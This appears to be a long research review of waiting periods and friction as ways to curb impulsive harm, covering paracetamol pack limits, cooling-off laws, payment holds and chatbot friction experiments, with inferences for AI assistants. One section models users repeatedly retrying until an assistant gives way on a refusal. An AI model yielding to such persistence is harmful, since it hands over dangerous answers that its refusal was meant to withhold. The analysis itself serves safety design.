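The best-known challenge came from Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*. They agreed that paracetamol deaths had fallen, from a peak of 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004. But deaths involving aspirin, antidepressants and compound painkillers containing paracetamol had also risen until 1997 and then declined. Suicides by methods other than drugs were falling too. If people were becoming less likely to kill themselves, or less likely to do so with drugs, paracetamol deaths would have fallen even without the pack-size limits.

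To test this, Morgan and colleagues divided the death rate for each comparison group by the rate for paracetamol, year by year. If the law had specifically reduced paracetamol deaths, this ratio should have jumped after 1998. They found no significant jump for aspirin or antidepressants, and argued that their confidence intervals were narrow enough to reveal even a fairly small difference. They concluded there was little evidence that deaths from paracetamol fell more than deaths from other drugs or suicides without drugs.

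Their own results are less negative than that conclusion. Paracetamol deaths dropped significantly more sharply than deaths from compound painkillers (p = 0.012) and suicides without drugs (p = 0.025). The gap with compound painkillers then narrowed, at a rate that would have closed it in about four years. Aspirin is a poor comparison because the law restricted it too, so only the comparison with antidepressants clearly supports the sceptical reading.

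In *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, published alongside the study, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) offered a separate explanation for each of the other declines. Doctors were prescribing newer antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose. Some deaths recorded under compound painkillers probably also involved ordinary paracetamol, so the law may have prevented some of those. Catalytic converters had made car exhaust less deadly, which reduced suicides that did not involve drugs. These explanations are plausible, but Buckley and Gunnell did not test them, and they require several unrelated declines to have coincided.

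The longer series is evidence of a real effect, though probably one smaller than 43 percent. By 2009, deaths from other drugs had fallen 25 percent below their earlier trend, without a sudden drop in 1998. Adjusting for this hardly changed Hawton and colleagues' estimate. A cruder and harsher correction is to assume that paracetamol deaths would also have fallen by 25 percent without the law. The law would then have reduced them by a further 24 percent, preventing about 320 deaths instead of 765. This probably overcorrects, since safer antidepressants would not have made paracetamol safer. The 24 percent figure is still close to the 22 percent fall in the first year.

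A general decline in suicidal behaviour should have reduced the number of overdoses, but non-fatal paracetamol cases at the Oxford hospital averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 a year after it. The number of tablets taken did fall, which Gunnell and colleagues call perhaps the most convincing evidence that the law worked. Better hospital treatment could also have made overdoses less deadly, but its effect would have been gradual, so it explains the continuing decline in deaths over the following decade better than it explains the early fall.

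Pack limits may have reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning only briefly. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, reports that the limits reduced admissions and had mixed effects on deaths. But the main review behind that statement relied on studies that followed patients for only a year or two. In the 2004 study, hospital cases fell by 15 percent in the first year and then returned to their earlier level.

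#### Scotland

Scotland had the same law but did not see the same benefit. Bateman and Gorman, in *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death*, found no reduction in deaths, and paracetamol's share of poisoning deaths in hospital increased by about a third. Most deaths involving paracetamol in any form were due to co-proxamol, a prescription compound that the pack limits did not cover. Deaths from ordinary paracetamol were few enough that a fall of 20 or 30 percent would be hard to detect.

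This explains why a benefit might be hard to see in Scotland, but it does not explain an increase. The Scottish data remain the best reason to doubt that the English and Welsh figures show the effect of the law alone. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* puts Scottish hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning, including accidental cases, at around 5,800 a year, so much of the problem remained despite the law.

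### Shops, repeat purchases and the Irish comparison

A limit on each pack does little if shops sell several packs at once. According to Buckley and Gunnell, researchers in London found that three years after the UK law, 46 percent of people who came to hospital with an overdose had bought their tablets in a way that went against the spirit of the rules. They suspected that poor implementation, rather than a flaw in the idea, explained the modest benefits.

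Compliance looked better in the Oxford interviews. Ten of the 60 patients had tried to exceed the recommended limit in a single purchase, and four had succeeded. Nine said they knew about the limit and had made more than one purchase because of it. Gunnell and colleagues judged that shops were following the guidance reasonably well. But the limit applies only to individual sales, because nobody checks what a customer has bought elsewhere.

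Ireland had a stricter rule from October 2001. Pharmacies could sell at most 24 tablets and other shops at most 12, with one pack per customer. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, compared 3,509 overdoses treated in Irish hospitals with 4,858 in six English hospitals and found no significant overall difference in the size of the overdoses. Irish overdoses were smaller only among women aged 35 and over, and the difference was slight.

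The researchers also reported that Irish patients used more packs, an average of 2.63 compared with 2.07 in England. They calculated these figures by dividing the number of tablets by each country's standard shop pack size and rounding up, rather than by counting packs. The same overdose could therefore count as more packs in Ireland than in England, but never as fewer, so the higher Irish average may not reflect repeat purchases.

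In test purchases in Dublin after the law took effect, researchers bought more than the legal amount in a single transaction at half of the pharmacies and most of the other shops they visited. Little had changed a year later. The Irish result may therefore be better evidence about enforcement than about the ideal pack size. Many Irish patients, unlike patients in England, also had to pay for emergency care, which may have kept some people with smaller overdoses away from hospital and out of the Irish data.

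### Newer rules in Denmark and Australia

Denmark restricts both pack size and the buyer's age. After it banned the sale of non-opioid painkillers to people under 18, poisoning admissions in that age group fell by 17 percent, according to Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026) in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*. That figure doesn't show whether the pack limit works. Danish adults have not found paracetamol hard to get. Consumption has reached a record of just over 180 tablets per person a year, according to Fruergaard (2026) in *Direktør slår alarm*.

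South Korea instead widened access, allowing convenience stores and supermarkets to sell paracetamol from 2012. Chidiac and colleagues note that overdoses and repeat self-poisoning among adolescents then increased. But a 2022 expert report for Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, found that self-poisoning with all substances had risen steeply among older children and adolescents worldwide over the same decade, so wider access may not be the cause.

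The same expert report led Australia to tighten its own rules in February 2025. Supermarket packs shrank from 20 tablets to 16, and pharmacies in most states may now display packs of up to 50, according to The Nightly's *Panadol products to shrink this month ahead of sweeping paracetamol changes*. People with chronic pain can still get larger packs, but they have to ask at the pharmacy counter, as Gisev and Hopkins note in *New paracetamol sales rules in Australia begin on February 1*. This combines a quantity limit with a mild form of staged access. Hospital + Healthcare's *TGA makes final decision on paracetamol pack sizes* reports that the regulator also asked people not to stockpile tablets at home, because the limit alone cannot prevent it.

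Chidiac and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the Australian change was too recent to evaluate fully. Their data cover 24,092 hospital admissions in New South Wales and end in 2020. More than one in five people admitted after an intentional overdose later poisoned themselves again, most of them within a year, and about half of the first repeats did not involve paracetamol. The researchers expect smaller packs to make some overdoses less severe, but not to stop people from overdosing again.

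### What a limit on tablets implies for information

All of these studies measured a physical product, so any lesson for AI assistants is an inference. The British evidence suggests that a quantity limit can work even when people can easily buy more, because many of them act quickly and use whatever is nearby, and the limit leaves fewer tablets in the house. An AI assistant's answer is different because the user can keep it indefinitely.

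The household calculation above depends on people using tablets up, whereas an answer is still there after someone reads it. A person who receives one answer a day for a month has thirty at the end, and can search them in seconds and send copies to anyone. A cap on answers therefore slows the growth of the collection but does not limit its final size, which makes it more like a waiting period than a smaller pack.

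Information also differs from tablets because a single short answer may contain everything a person needs, whereas a smaller supply of tablets generally means a less dangerous overdose. The man who is furious with his brother has only one question, so any limit above zero would let him get the answer while he is still angry.

Smaller packs reduced how much paracetamol people had at home but did not restrict their access to information about suicide, which had also influenced some people in the Oxford interviews. Eight of the 60 had looked up suicide methods online, and five of them said that what they read had influenced their choice. Others had been influenced by news stories.

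#### AI services that work more like stock

The comparison with tablets is closer when harm requires repeated use, as when a user tries repeatedly to get an answer that an assistant should refuse. Suppose the assistant gives way on 2 percent of attempts, an illustrative figure, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 percent for ten attempts and 87 percent for a hundred. With a cap of ten attempts a day, someone acting on impulse would most likely fail that day, but someone who used all ten every day would probably succeed within ten days. As with paracetamol, the limit would mainly stop people who act quickly and don't persist. Unlike a tablet, though, the answer could be kept and reused after a single success.

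A cap on output also reduces harm when someone uses an AI system to write abusive messages to hundreds of people, because each message does its own harm. The cap is less effective if the sender can save up messages over several days or send the same one to everybody. It would work better for tasks that need new output each time, such as replying to each victim in a long fraud.

Daily time limits on chatbots can restrict something that users cannot stockpile as they can paracetamol. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours during a crisis is using the live exchange, and rereading yesterday's transcript is a poor substitute for a new reply. Whether such limits help people in distress is a separate question.

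A fact, a set of instructions and a finished computer program are at the other extreme. Each remains useful after the session ends, so limiting the session's length or the number of later requests doesn't stop anyone from using it. Such limits don't work for an open-weight model either, because anyone who has downloaded it can generate unlimited answers at home, and no seller can ration them.

An AI company can count every request from the same account and apply the limit to the total, whereas a supermarket cashier cannot know what a customer bought earlier that day. This would address much of the repeat-purchase problem within one service, as long as each person had only one account. It would not cover requests to other companies, just as a British pharmacy's limit does not cover what the customer buys in the shop next door.

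## Time to reconsider: cooling-off laws and payment holds

Cooling-off laws let a sale go through at once and give the buyer a few days to cancel it, whereas firearm waits and pack limits apply before people have what they want. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) distinguishes cooling-off laws from the compulsory waits, often called by the same name, before decisions such as divorce and abortion.

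A buyer who has a right to cancel and does nothing keeps the purchase. But when a person does nothing after a compulsory wait, the decision lapses if it needed their confirmation and otherwise takes effect.

The US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before taking a borrower's home as security. In 1968, when the House and Senate reconciled their bills, they replaced this waiting period with a right to cancel within three business days afterwards (Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). Their joint report gave no reason for the change, and Congress apparently did not discuss the difference between the two designs.

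### Three days in the United States, 14 in Europe

American cooling-off laws followed a British act of 1964, and many of the early ones targeted door-to-door sellers. Supporters argued that customers can't walk away from a seller in their own home as they could in a shop, and that some people sign just to make the salesman leave. The pressure should fade once he has gone, so a few days seemed long enough to reconsider.

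The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, adopted its national *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* in the early 1970s. The rule lets a buyer cancel for any reason until midnight on the third business day after the sale. It covers sales of $25 or more in the buyer's home and $130 or more in places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The seller must give the buyer two copies of a cancellation form, tell them about the right aloud, and refund the money within ten business days of a cancellation. A buyer can waive the right only in a signed statement, in their own handwriting, that describes the emergency requiring the waiver.

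The rule does not cover sales made entirely online, by post or by phone, as the FTC explains in its consumer guide. It therefore does not apply in most of the places where people now buy on impulse.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, in the consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2022), gives customers 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. Member states may extend this to 30 days for contracts made during unsolicited home visits. For goods, the period starts on delivery, so buyers can inspect what they bought before deciding. They may have to pay the return postage, and they are liable for any loss of value if they handle the goods more than an inspection requires. If the trader doesn't tell customers about the right to withdraw, it lasts up to a year longer.

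Since 19 June 2026, online merchants selling to EU consumers have also had to display a withdrawal function prominently, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). The law firm says sellers had often hidden the right to withdraw behind unclear forms. The button makes cancelling easier, and sales data from before and after June could show how much difference this makes.

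### How few buyers cancel

Sovern, a law professor in New York, tested the American approach by surveying sellers. In 2010 his research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Those 155 businesses had issued at least 162,546 notices in total.

Thirty-five percent of these sellers said that no buyer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. The results rely on sellers' memories, and nine in ten businesses refused to take part. Sovern points out that firms willing to help a researcher without pay may be less likely to pressure customers, so the survey could have missed the sellers whose customers most need the right to cancel.

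Two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981 suggested that consumers rarely used the cooling-off rule. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something at home, at a sales party or at work, and none had used the rule to cancel. In the other, executives at direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days, though many of the executives did not know their company's figures.

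A low cancellation rate does not by itself show that the right to cancel is useless. If only one sale in a hundred is a mistake, a 1 percent rate could mean that every mistaken buyer cancelled. The right might also work without being used, by discouraging sellers from pressuring customers who could cancel the next day. In his article, Sovern found this implausible because unscrupulous sellers have little reason to fear cancellations that rarely happen. He later conceded, in an interview for Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that sellers may offer better deals because of the right.

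### Why people keep purchases they regret

Some buyers may not know that they can cancel. In Sovern's study, 27 percent of sellers who mentioned the right aloud said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 53 percent of those who relied on the written notice. One contractor did not mention it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

Sovern also reports that sellers who mentioned the right to cancel were more than twice as likely to have a cancellation rate above 1 percent. This result is less certain because eleven sellers, all in the group that mentioned the right, gave vague answers such as "very few", which he counted as 1 to 5 percent. If those answers meant less than 1 percent, the share of that group with rates above 1 percent falls from 43 percent to about 33 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other group. His choice does not affect the difference between the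 groups in the share of sellers with no cancellations. But sellers decided for themselves whether to mention the right, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Sovern recommends that lawmakers require spoken notice more widely. The FTC's door-to-door rule already requires it, but many contractors fall under the 1968 lending law instead. Enforcement also affects awareness. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)259* (2017), only 37 percent of the websites that national authorities checked in 2015 gave customers the required information before a sale. After the authorities followed up, 88 percent did.

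About 80 percent of the buyers in the 1981 consumer survey said they had learned of the right before agreeing to the purchase, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that most were simply satisfied. The survey partly supports him, since only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied, and 63 percent of those who took no action said they "weren't that dissatisfied". But 27 percent thought acting would do no good, and the same share did not want to offend the salesperson. Even after the visit, some buyers evidently still felt the social pressure that the rule was meant to relieve.

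Complaints to the Michigan Consumer Council are better evidence that unhappy buyers fail to cancel, because everyone who complained had a grievance. In 1971, when Michigan already had a cooling-off law, a council representative told the FTC that of 68 people who had complained about door-to-door sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Some of the others may have discovered the problem too late. In the 1981 survey, about 82 percent of buyers received their goods after the three days had passed, so they could not inspect them in time to cancel. The European period for goods avoids this problem because it starts on delivery.

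People also grow attached to what they have. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had been given. A second experiment found a similar effect when people held only a restaurant coupon, so a signed contract might be enough to create the attachment. Buyers may also play down signs that they chose badly, or never get round to cancelling. The purchase itself may therefore change buyers' preferences, whereas the argument for cooling-off assumes that buyers return to their earlier preferences after the sale.

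A right to cancel may encourage the purchases it is meant to undo. A hesitant customer might sign because they can cancel later, and then never do so. When Sovern asked sellers about this, 31 percent of those who answered thought the right made customers more willing to buy, while 58 percent thought it did not.

Asking people to decide again might work better than leaving them to act on their own. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that customers offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A witness at the 1971 hearings had similarly proposed that a door-to-door sale not become final until the buyer sent an approval notice, so the sale would not go through if the buyer did nothing.

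### Large help for some, small costs for the rest

One reason to keep a right that so few people use is that it costs sellers very little. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing. In the 1960s, direct sellers had predicted disaster, and one executive had told the Senate that such a law would destroy the industry. When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, only one merchant objected, because the fresh fish it sold would spoil before it could get them back.

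Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, gave this reasoning a general form. They called a rule "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs little or nothing to people who do not. (George Loewenstein, who described the hot-cold empathy gap, was one of the authors.) Their test is whether

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + Δπ > 0

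Here p is the share of people who would make a mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. I is the cost of running the rule, and Δπ is the change in firms' profits. A rule can pass this test without being asymmetric if a large benefit to some people outweighs a considerable cost to everyone else.

To compare the two designs, suppose that five buyers in a hundred are making a mistake that will cost each of them £400, and ignore the last two terms. A right to cancel that only one of the five uses saves £400 and costs the other 95 buyers almost nothing. A compulsory wait after which buyers must confirm might stop all five mistakes and save £2,000, but the other 95 have to wait too. The wait does more good only if it costs each of them less than about £17. That seems plausible when they are buying a set of encyclopedias but not when they need a leaking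 roof repaired.

Waiting periods can anger the buyers who have to wait. In the 1970s, RESPA, a US law on property sales, required at least twelve days between certain disclosures and the completion of a purchase. Some purchases took much longer to complete, and Sovern notes that some people suspected lenders of prolonging the delays to discredit the law. Angry buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law, and by the time Sovern wrote, buyers were entitled to see the final disclosures one business day before completion.

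A rule that passes a cost test may still achieve little. Sovern worries that a weak protection can stop legislators from looking for a better one. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that cooling-off laws have lasted because their justification changed over the twentieth century, from protecting consumers to correcting behavioural biases, not because they solved the original problem.

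### Compulsory waits before divorce and abortion

A compulsory wait should affect more decisions than a right to cancel, because it does not depend on anyone remembering to act. Studies of waiting periods for divorce and abortion show that this effect is hard to interpret.

In 2008 South Korea introduced a national waiting period for couples divorcing by mutual consent, after some courts had tried the idea. Couples with children generally wait three months and others one month, but a court can shorten or waive this in urgent cases such as domestic violence. Jungmin Lee, in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce* (2013), used the reform as a natural experiment and found that the wait significantly reduced the number of couples who finally divorced.

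If the wait had only postponed divorces, the number would have dipped and then recovered as couples finished waiting. A lasting fall suggests that some couples changed their plans, but it doesn't show whether they reconciled, separated without completing the paperwork, or stayed together unhappily. Divorce records also don't measure regret, either among those who stayed married or those who had to wait.

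US waiting periods for abortion usually combine a delay with counselling, and some also require an extra trip. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (2021), Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres studied a Tennessee law that took effect in 2015. Women had to attend counselling in person at least 48 hours before the procedure, so they had to visit the provider twice. Using difference-in-differences and a related method, Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimated that the law raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 53 to 69 percent. It raised some women's costs by as much as $929. The evidence that it reduced the total number of abortions was less conclusive.

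The clearest measured effect was therefore delay, often of much more than 48 hours, since a second trip meant another appointment and perhaps more time off work. If the total number of abortions did fall, some women may have changed their minds, while others may have still wanted an abortion but been unable to make two trips. Counts of procedures can't distinguish these groups, and people who disagree about abortion will judge the same fall differently.

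An earlier review by Theodore Joyce and colleagues (2009) suggests that having to travel for counselling matters more than the wait itself. In Mississippi, which required counselling in person, abortions fell, more women travelled to other states and more had the procedure later. The review found little measurable effect in places where women could receive the information by phone or post. The nominal length of a delay can therefore be a poor guide to the burden it imposes. A one-day wait that someone living nearby barely notices can add weeks for a person who has to arrange travel.

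### Holds on money

Payment holds are closer than cooling-off laws to what an AI assistant might do, since software applies them within seconds and most customers never encounter one. They also serve purposes other than letting an emotion fade.

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024 they have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect someone is defrauding the customer and they need time to investigate. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

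This hold applies only to payments that look suspicious, so it avoids the main objection to New Mexico's gun law, which was that the law made nearly everyone wait. It instead burdens customers whose legitimate payments the bank wrongly flags. A home buyer can lose the purchase if a deposit arrives four days late, and repaying the interest would not make up for that.

National fraud figures cannot isolate the effect of the new power to delay payments. In the same month, British regulators began requiring banks to reimburse most victims who had been tricked into sending money. That gave banks a strong reason to block suspicious payments even without the new power, so either change could explain a fall in losses.

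The UK's wait for new crypto investors is aimed more directly at impulse. From October 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, required crypto firms to wait at least 24 hours before making a first-time customer an offer to invest. The regulator calls this a cooling-off period, although it comes before the purchase. After the wait, the customer has to choose whether to continue, so people who lose interest do not invest by default.

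The wait applies only to a customer's first investment with each firm, so experienced customers are rarely delayed. It also does little to prevent an impulsive trade in the second week. The regulator introduced it together with risk warnings and a test of whether customers understood the product. To measure the effect of the 24-hour wait alone, firms would have to compare customers who faced the whole package with others who faced everything else but no wait. Counting dropouts would not be enough, because some may have bought from an overseas exchange and others may have given up on an investment that would have suited them.

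Singapore's delay applies to new digital tokens, the phone software that bank customers can use to prove who they are and approve transactions. In late 2021 criminals tricked hundreds of customers of one bank into revealing their login details, and could then set up tokens on their own devices. In January 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the banking industry announced that a new token would not become active for at least 12 hours.

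The 12-hour token delay gives customers time to see an alert and notice that somebody else has taken over their account, rather than time to calm down. It rarely inconveniences honest customers, who seldom change phones, and it slows thieves when they most need speed. It cannot help when a fraudster tricks customers into making the payment themselves. Reported scam losses in Singapore passed S$1 billion in 2024, but that total includes many scams of this kind, so it is not evidence that the delay failed.

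### Acts that an assistant can undo

European law already limits the right to withdraw from a purchase when what was bought cannot be given back. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, the right ends once a trader has fully performed a service or, for downloads and other digital content, as soon as supply begins. A paying customer must first have agreed to lose the right. A customer who withdraws from a contract for digital content must also stop using it and not pass it on. A company can enforce part of that by closing the customer's account, but the customer will still know what they have read.

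When a man wants information that would help him hurt his brother, a delay can therefore be useful only if it comes before the answer. Everyone else who asks the same question then has to wait too.

Cancellation works better for AI assistants when they act for their users, because some of those actions can be reversed. If an assistant buys a coat online for a customer in the EU, the customer should normally have the same 14 days to return it as if they had ordered it themselves. In the United States, the FTC's three-day rule would not apply to an online order, so the customer would depend on the shop's policy.

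For messages and transfers, a waiting period is useful before the assistant sends them, because afterwards they can be reversed only for a short time. An assistant could hold an angry email in the outbox for ten minutes so that the user could cancel it before the recipient sees it. Deleting the email after the recipient has read it achieves little. A bank can sometimes recover a transfer if the money is still in the receiving account, but a completed cryptocurrency payment generally cannot be reversed without the recipient's cooperation.

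The evidence from consumer sales suggests that an undo button alone would catch few mistakes, because people rarely revisit a decision without a prompt. Having the button might also make them less careful about what they delegate. Requiring a second decision should catch more mistakes, but it interrupts everyone, and frequent confirmation requests have their own problems. A designer could reserve them for acts that are both high-stakes and hard to reverse, such as a large payment to a new recipient. The assistant could still order a coat without asking twice. If a user asked at one in the morning to send his brother a threat, the assistant could hold the message until breakfast and then ask whether he still wanted to send it.

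## Added steps in software: prompts, short delays and confirmations

Software companies can test an extra step by showing it to a random half of their users and comparing what the two groups do, which no state has done with a firearm waiting period. But the steps companies have tested are far shorter than any legal wait, usually a few seconds or one more click, and they target milder problems, such as opening Instagram too often or insulting strangers.

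### Six seconds before opening an app

People who want to use their phones less can install an app called one sec. When they tap an app they have chosen to restrict, one sec shows an animation, six seconds long by default, and then lets them continue or give up. In a six-week field experiment, 280 users gave up on 36 percent of attempts. They also made 37 percent fewer attempts by the end than in the first week. Together, the two changes reduced openings by 57 percent. Some of that reduction might have happened anyway, because people who install such an app have already decided to cut down.

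An online experiment with 500 people used video clips to test each part of the app one sec separately. Offering a way to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. Similarly, customers with a cooling-off period rarely reconsidered until the seller asked them to decide again.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, examined the records of 1,039 existing users, covering an average of 13.4 weeks per user and 1.3 million attempts to open a restricted app. Users gave up on a third of all attempts. Over time they made fewer attempts but also gave up on a smaller share of them.

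One explanation is that users stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so more of the remaining attempts had a purpose. Another is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning or prompt they see often. Users described both. One said they had lost the reflex and now usually had an objective when they tapped an app, while another wrote that "my brain has gotten used to the waiting". In the earlier experiment, app openings were still much lower after six weeks, so habituation had not cancelled the benefit by then.

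Users can also stop using one sec whenever they like. About 27 percent took at least one break of two days or more, and attempts to open restricted apps rose steeply just before these breaks. That could mean people removed the delay when they most wanted to open a restricted app. But part of the rise comes from the method. Haliburton and colleagues counted each break from the user's last recorded attempt, so the hour before a break always contains at least one attempt.

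### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial with 219,052 users in which Twitter prompted people who were about to post something offensive. The stated aim was to interrupt people acting in the heat of the moment. Software looked for replies containing threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. Half of the users who wrote one were shown it again before it was posted and could send, edit or delete it. The other half posted as usual.

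Users sent 69 percent of these replies unchanged, edited 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were just as offensive (some users had only put asterisks in a swear word) and three were more offensive. The prompt therefore stopped or softened about 17 percent of the replies it interrupted.

The overall effect was smaller, a 6.4 percent fall in offensive replies. Users who saw prompts sent an average of 5.8 each, compared with 6.2 in the comparison group. That group sent about six replies each that the software rated as offensive, but wrote only about two that qualified for a prompt. Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day, so people who posted many insults in one day could send most of them without interruption.

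The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt did not make people leave conversations. It also seems to have influenced what they wrote later, since 12.9 percent fewer users in the group that saw prompts went on to write a fifth qualifying reply. But people responded less to the prompt with repetition, cancelling 11 percent of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

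Katsaros and colleagues also checked whether users deleted fewer tweets afterwards, as they should have if the prompt caught tweets they would have regretted. Deletions did not change, but this is only weak evidence against the hot-state explanation. The average user deleted about 18 tweets during the trial and wrote only about two that qualified for a prompt, so even a large effect on those two would have been hard to detect.

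All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study. Even so, the study is the best evidence here on anger, because it randomly assigned people and recorded what they did in real arguments. It tested a prompt without a delay, and people went ahead at once about seven times in ten.

### Positive friction and reliance on AI

Designers call a deliberate obstacle "positive friction" when it is meant to benefit the user. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* describes four purposes: strengthening self-control, interrupting automatic behaviour, prompting people to act, and allowing exploration that a focus on efficiency would prevent. Its example of too little friction is Amazon's one-click ordering, which removes a useful pause before an impulsive purchase.

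One sec and Twitter's prompt are mainly meant to help people control themselves. Most experiments with AI assistants have instead targeted automatic behaviour, especially the habit of accepting an AI's answer without checking it. Participants in these experiments were not trying to resist an urge, so the results are limited evidence about impulsive harm.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues began this line of work with *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some faced a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a wait before the AI's suggestion appears. *An Experimental Comparison of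 Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

These steps reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, finding them frustrating or complex. The steps also mainly helped participants with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were not enraged, and people in a rage are unlikely to want to think hard. Steps that work by encouraging effortful thinking may therefore fail with enraged users, for whom they matter most.

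### Making chatbot users work harder

Later experiments moved from advice on decisions to ordinary chatbots. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with six altered chatbots, an ordinary one and no AI at all. The alterations worked in three ways:

- Users had to contribute more, either by writing a prompt of at least 20 words or by drafting their own answer before the chatbot replied.
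- Users had limited access to the reply. They could read it only while holding down four keys, or for 15 seconds at a time.
- The chatbot gave less. It answered in a single sentence, or only asked questions in return.

All six altered chatbots increased the workload and the time taken. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the version that had a 20-word minimum. On average, people finished faster with no AI than with any of the altered chatbots. But with the altered chatbots, people felt more strongly that the text was their own, and with most versions they remembered more of it. They recalled about 78 percent of what they had written with the chatbot that only asked questions, compared with 38 percent with the ordinary one and 88 percent when they wrote alone.

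Some participants satisfied the rules without doing the thinking, for instance by padding short prompts with filler. When the chatbot could give only one sentence at a time, people sent an average of six messages instead of two and assembled the answer in pieces. Limiting the length of each reply may therefore slow a determined user without changing the answer they end up with.

Chen and Gero also considered withholding each reply for longer, the design most like a firearm waiting period, but dropped the idea before the experiment. A long wait seemed out of proportion to a quick exchange of messages and likely to feel like a punishment. They thought it might suit products meant to discourage use, but that was not their aim.

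A related experiment suggests that people will sit through a fairly long delay to avoid effort. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, wanted people to write longer prompts for short stories. In one version, anyone whose prompt had fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button. The time shrank in proportion to the length of the prompt:

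seconds to hold = 60 × (1 − words ÷ 150)

The 29 participants wrote longer prompts than they did with an ordinary button and felt more ownership of the stories, but they reported more effort and frustration. The median prompt in this version was 35 words, which meant holding the button for 46 seconds. Half of the participants accepted a wait at least that long rather than write more. They were paid volunteers, which gave them a reason to finish, but an angry person who badly wants an answer also has a reason to wait.

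### Does waiting make people think?

A delay can let time pass, and it can also make people do something useful with that time. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in an experiment with 398 people. Participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week, then checked eight AI-written passages for errors without help.

One group had no AI and another had a standard chatbot from the start. The other two groups began with a tutor-like assistant that guided them but would not write the text. In the "engagement" group, participants got the standard chatbot once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Each participant in the "timer" group was matched with someone in the engagement group and got the chatbot after the same number of minutes, regardless of what they had written.

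| Group | Minutes writing | Minutes checking passages | Prompts sent | Share of essay copied word for word from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 3.4 | 47% |
| Engagement | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27% |
| Timer | 27.6 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 25% |

Both restricted groups copied much less text than the group with the standard chatbot. The engagement group also checked the later passages faster than the timer group, with similar accuracy. Total time on the two tasks did not differ significantly between the groups, so having to think first seems to have moved effort earlier without adding to it.

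The timer group's results warrant caution. Of its 94 members, 34 never received the standard chatbot before handing in their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault. This lack of access would by itself reduce copying. Su and colleagues also recruited this group after the others instead of assigning people to it at random.

Many people in the timer group did not use the wait to think. Of the 60 who received the chatbot, 16 had written nothing by the time the wait ended, and only 22 had met the standard required of the engagement group.

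Thinking during a delay matters less for preventing impulsive harm than for writing essays. A writer who waits without thinking gains nothing, but anger may fade while a person sleeps or watches television. However, the delays in these chatbot experiments ended within minutes, which may be too soon for anger to fade.

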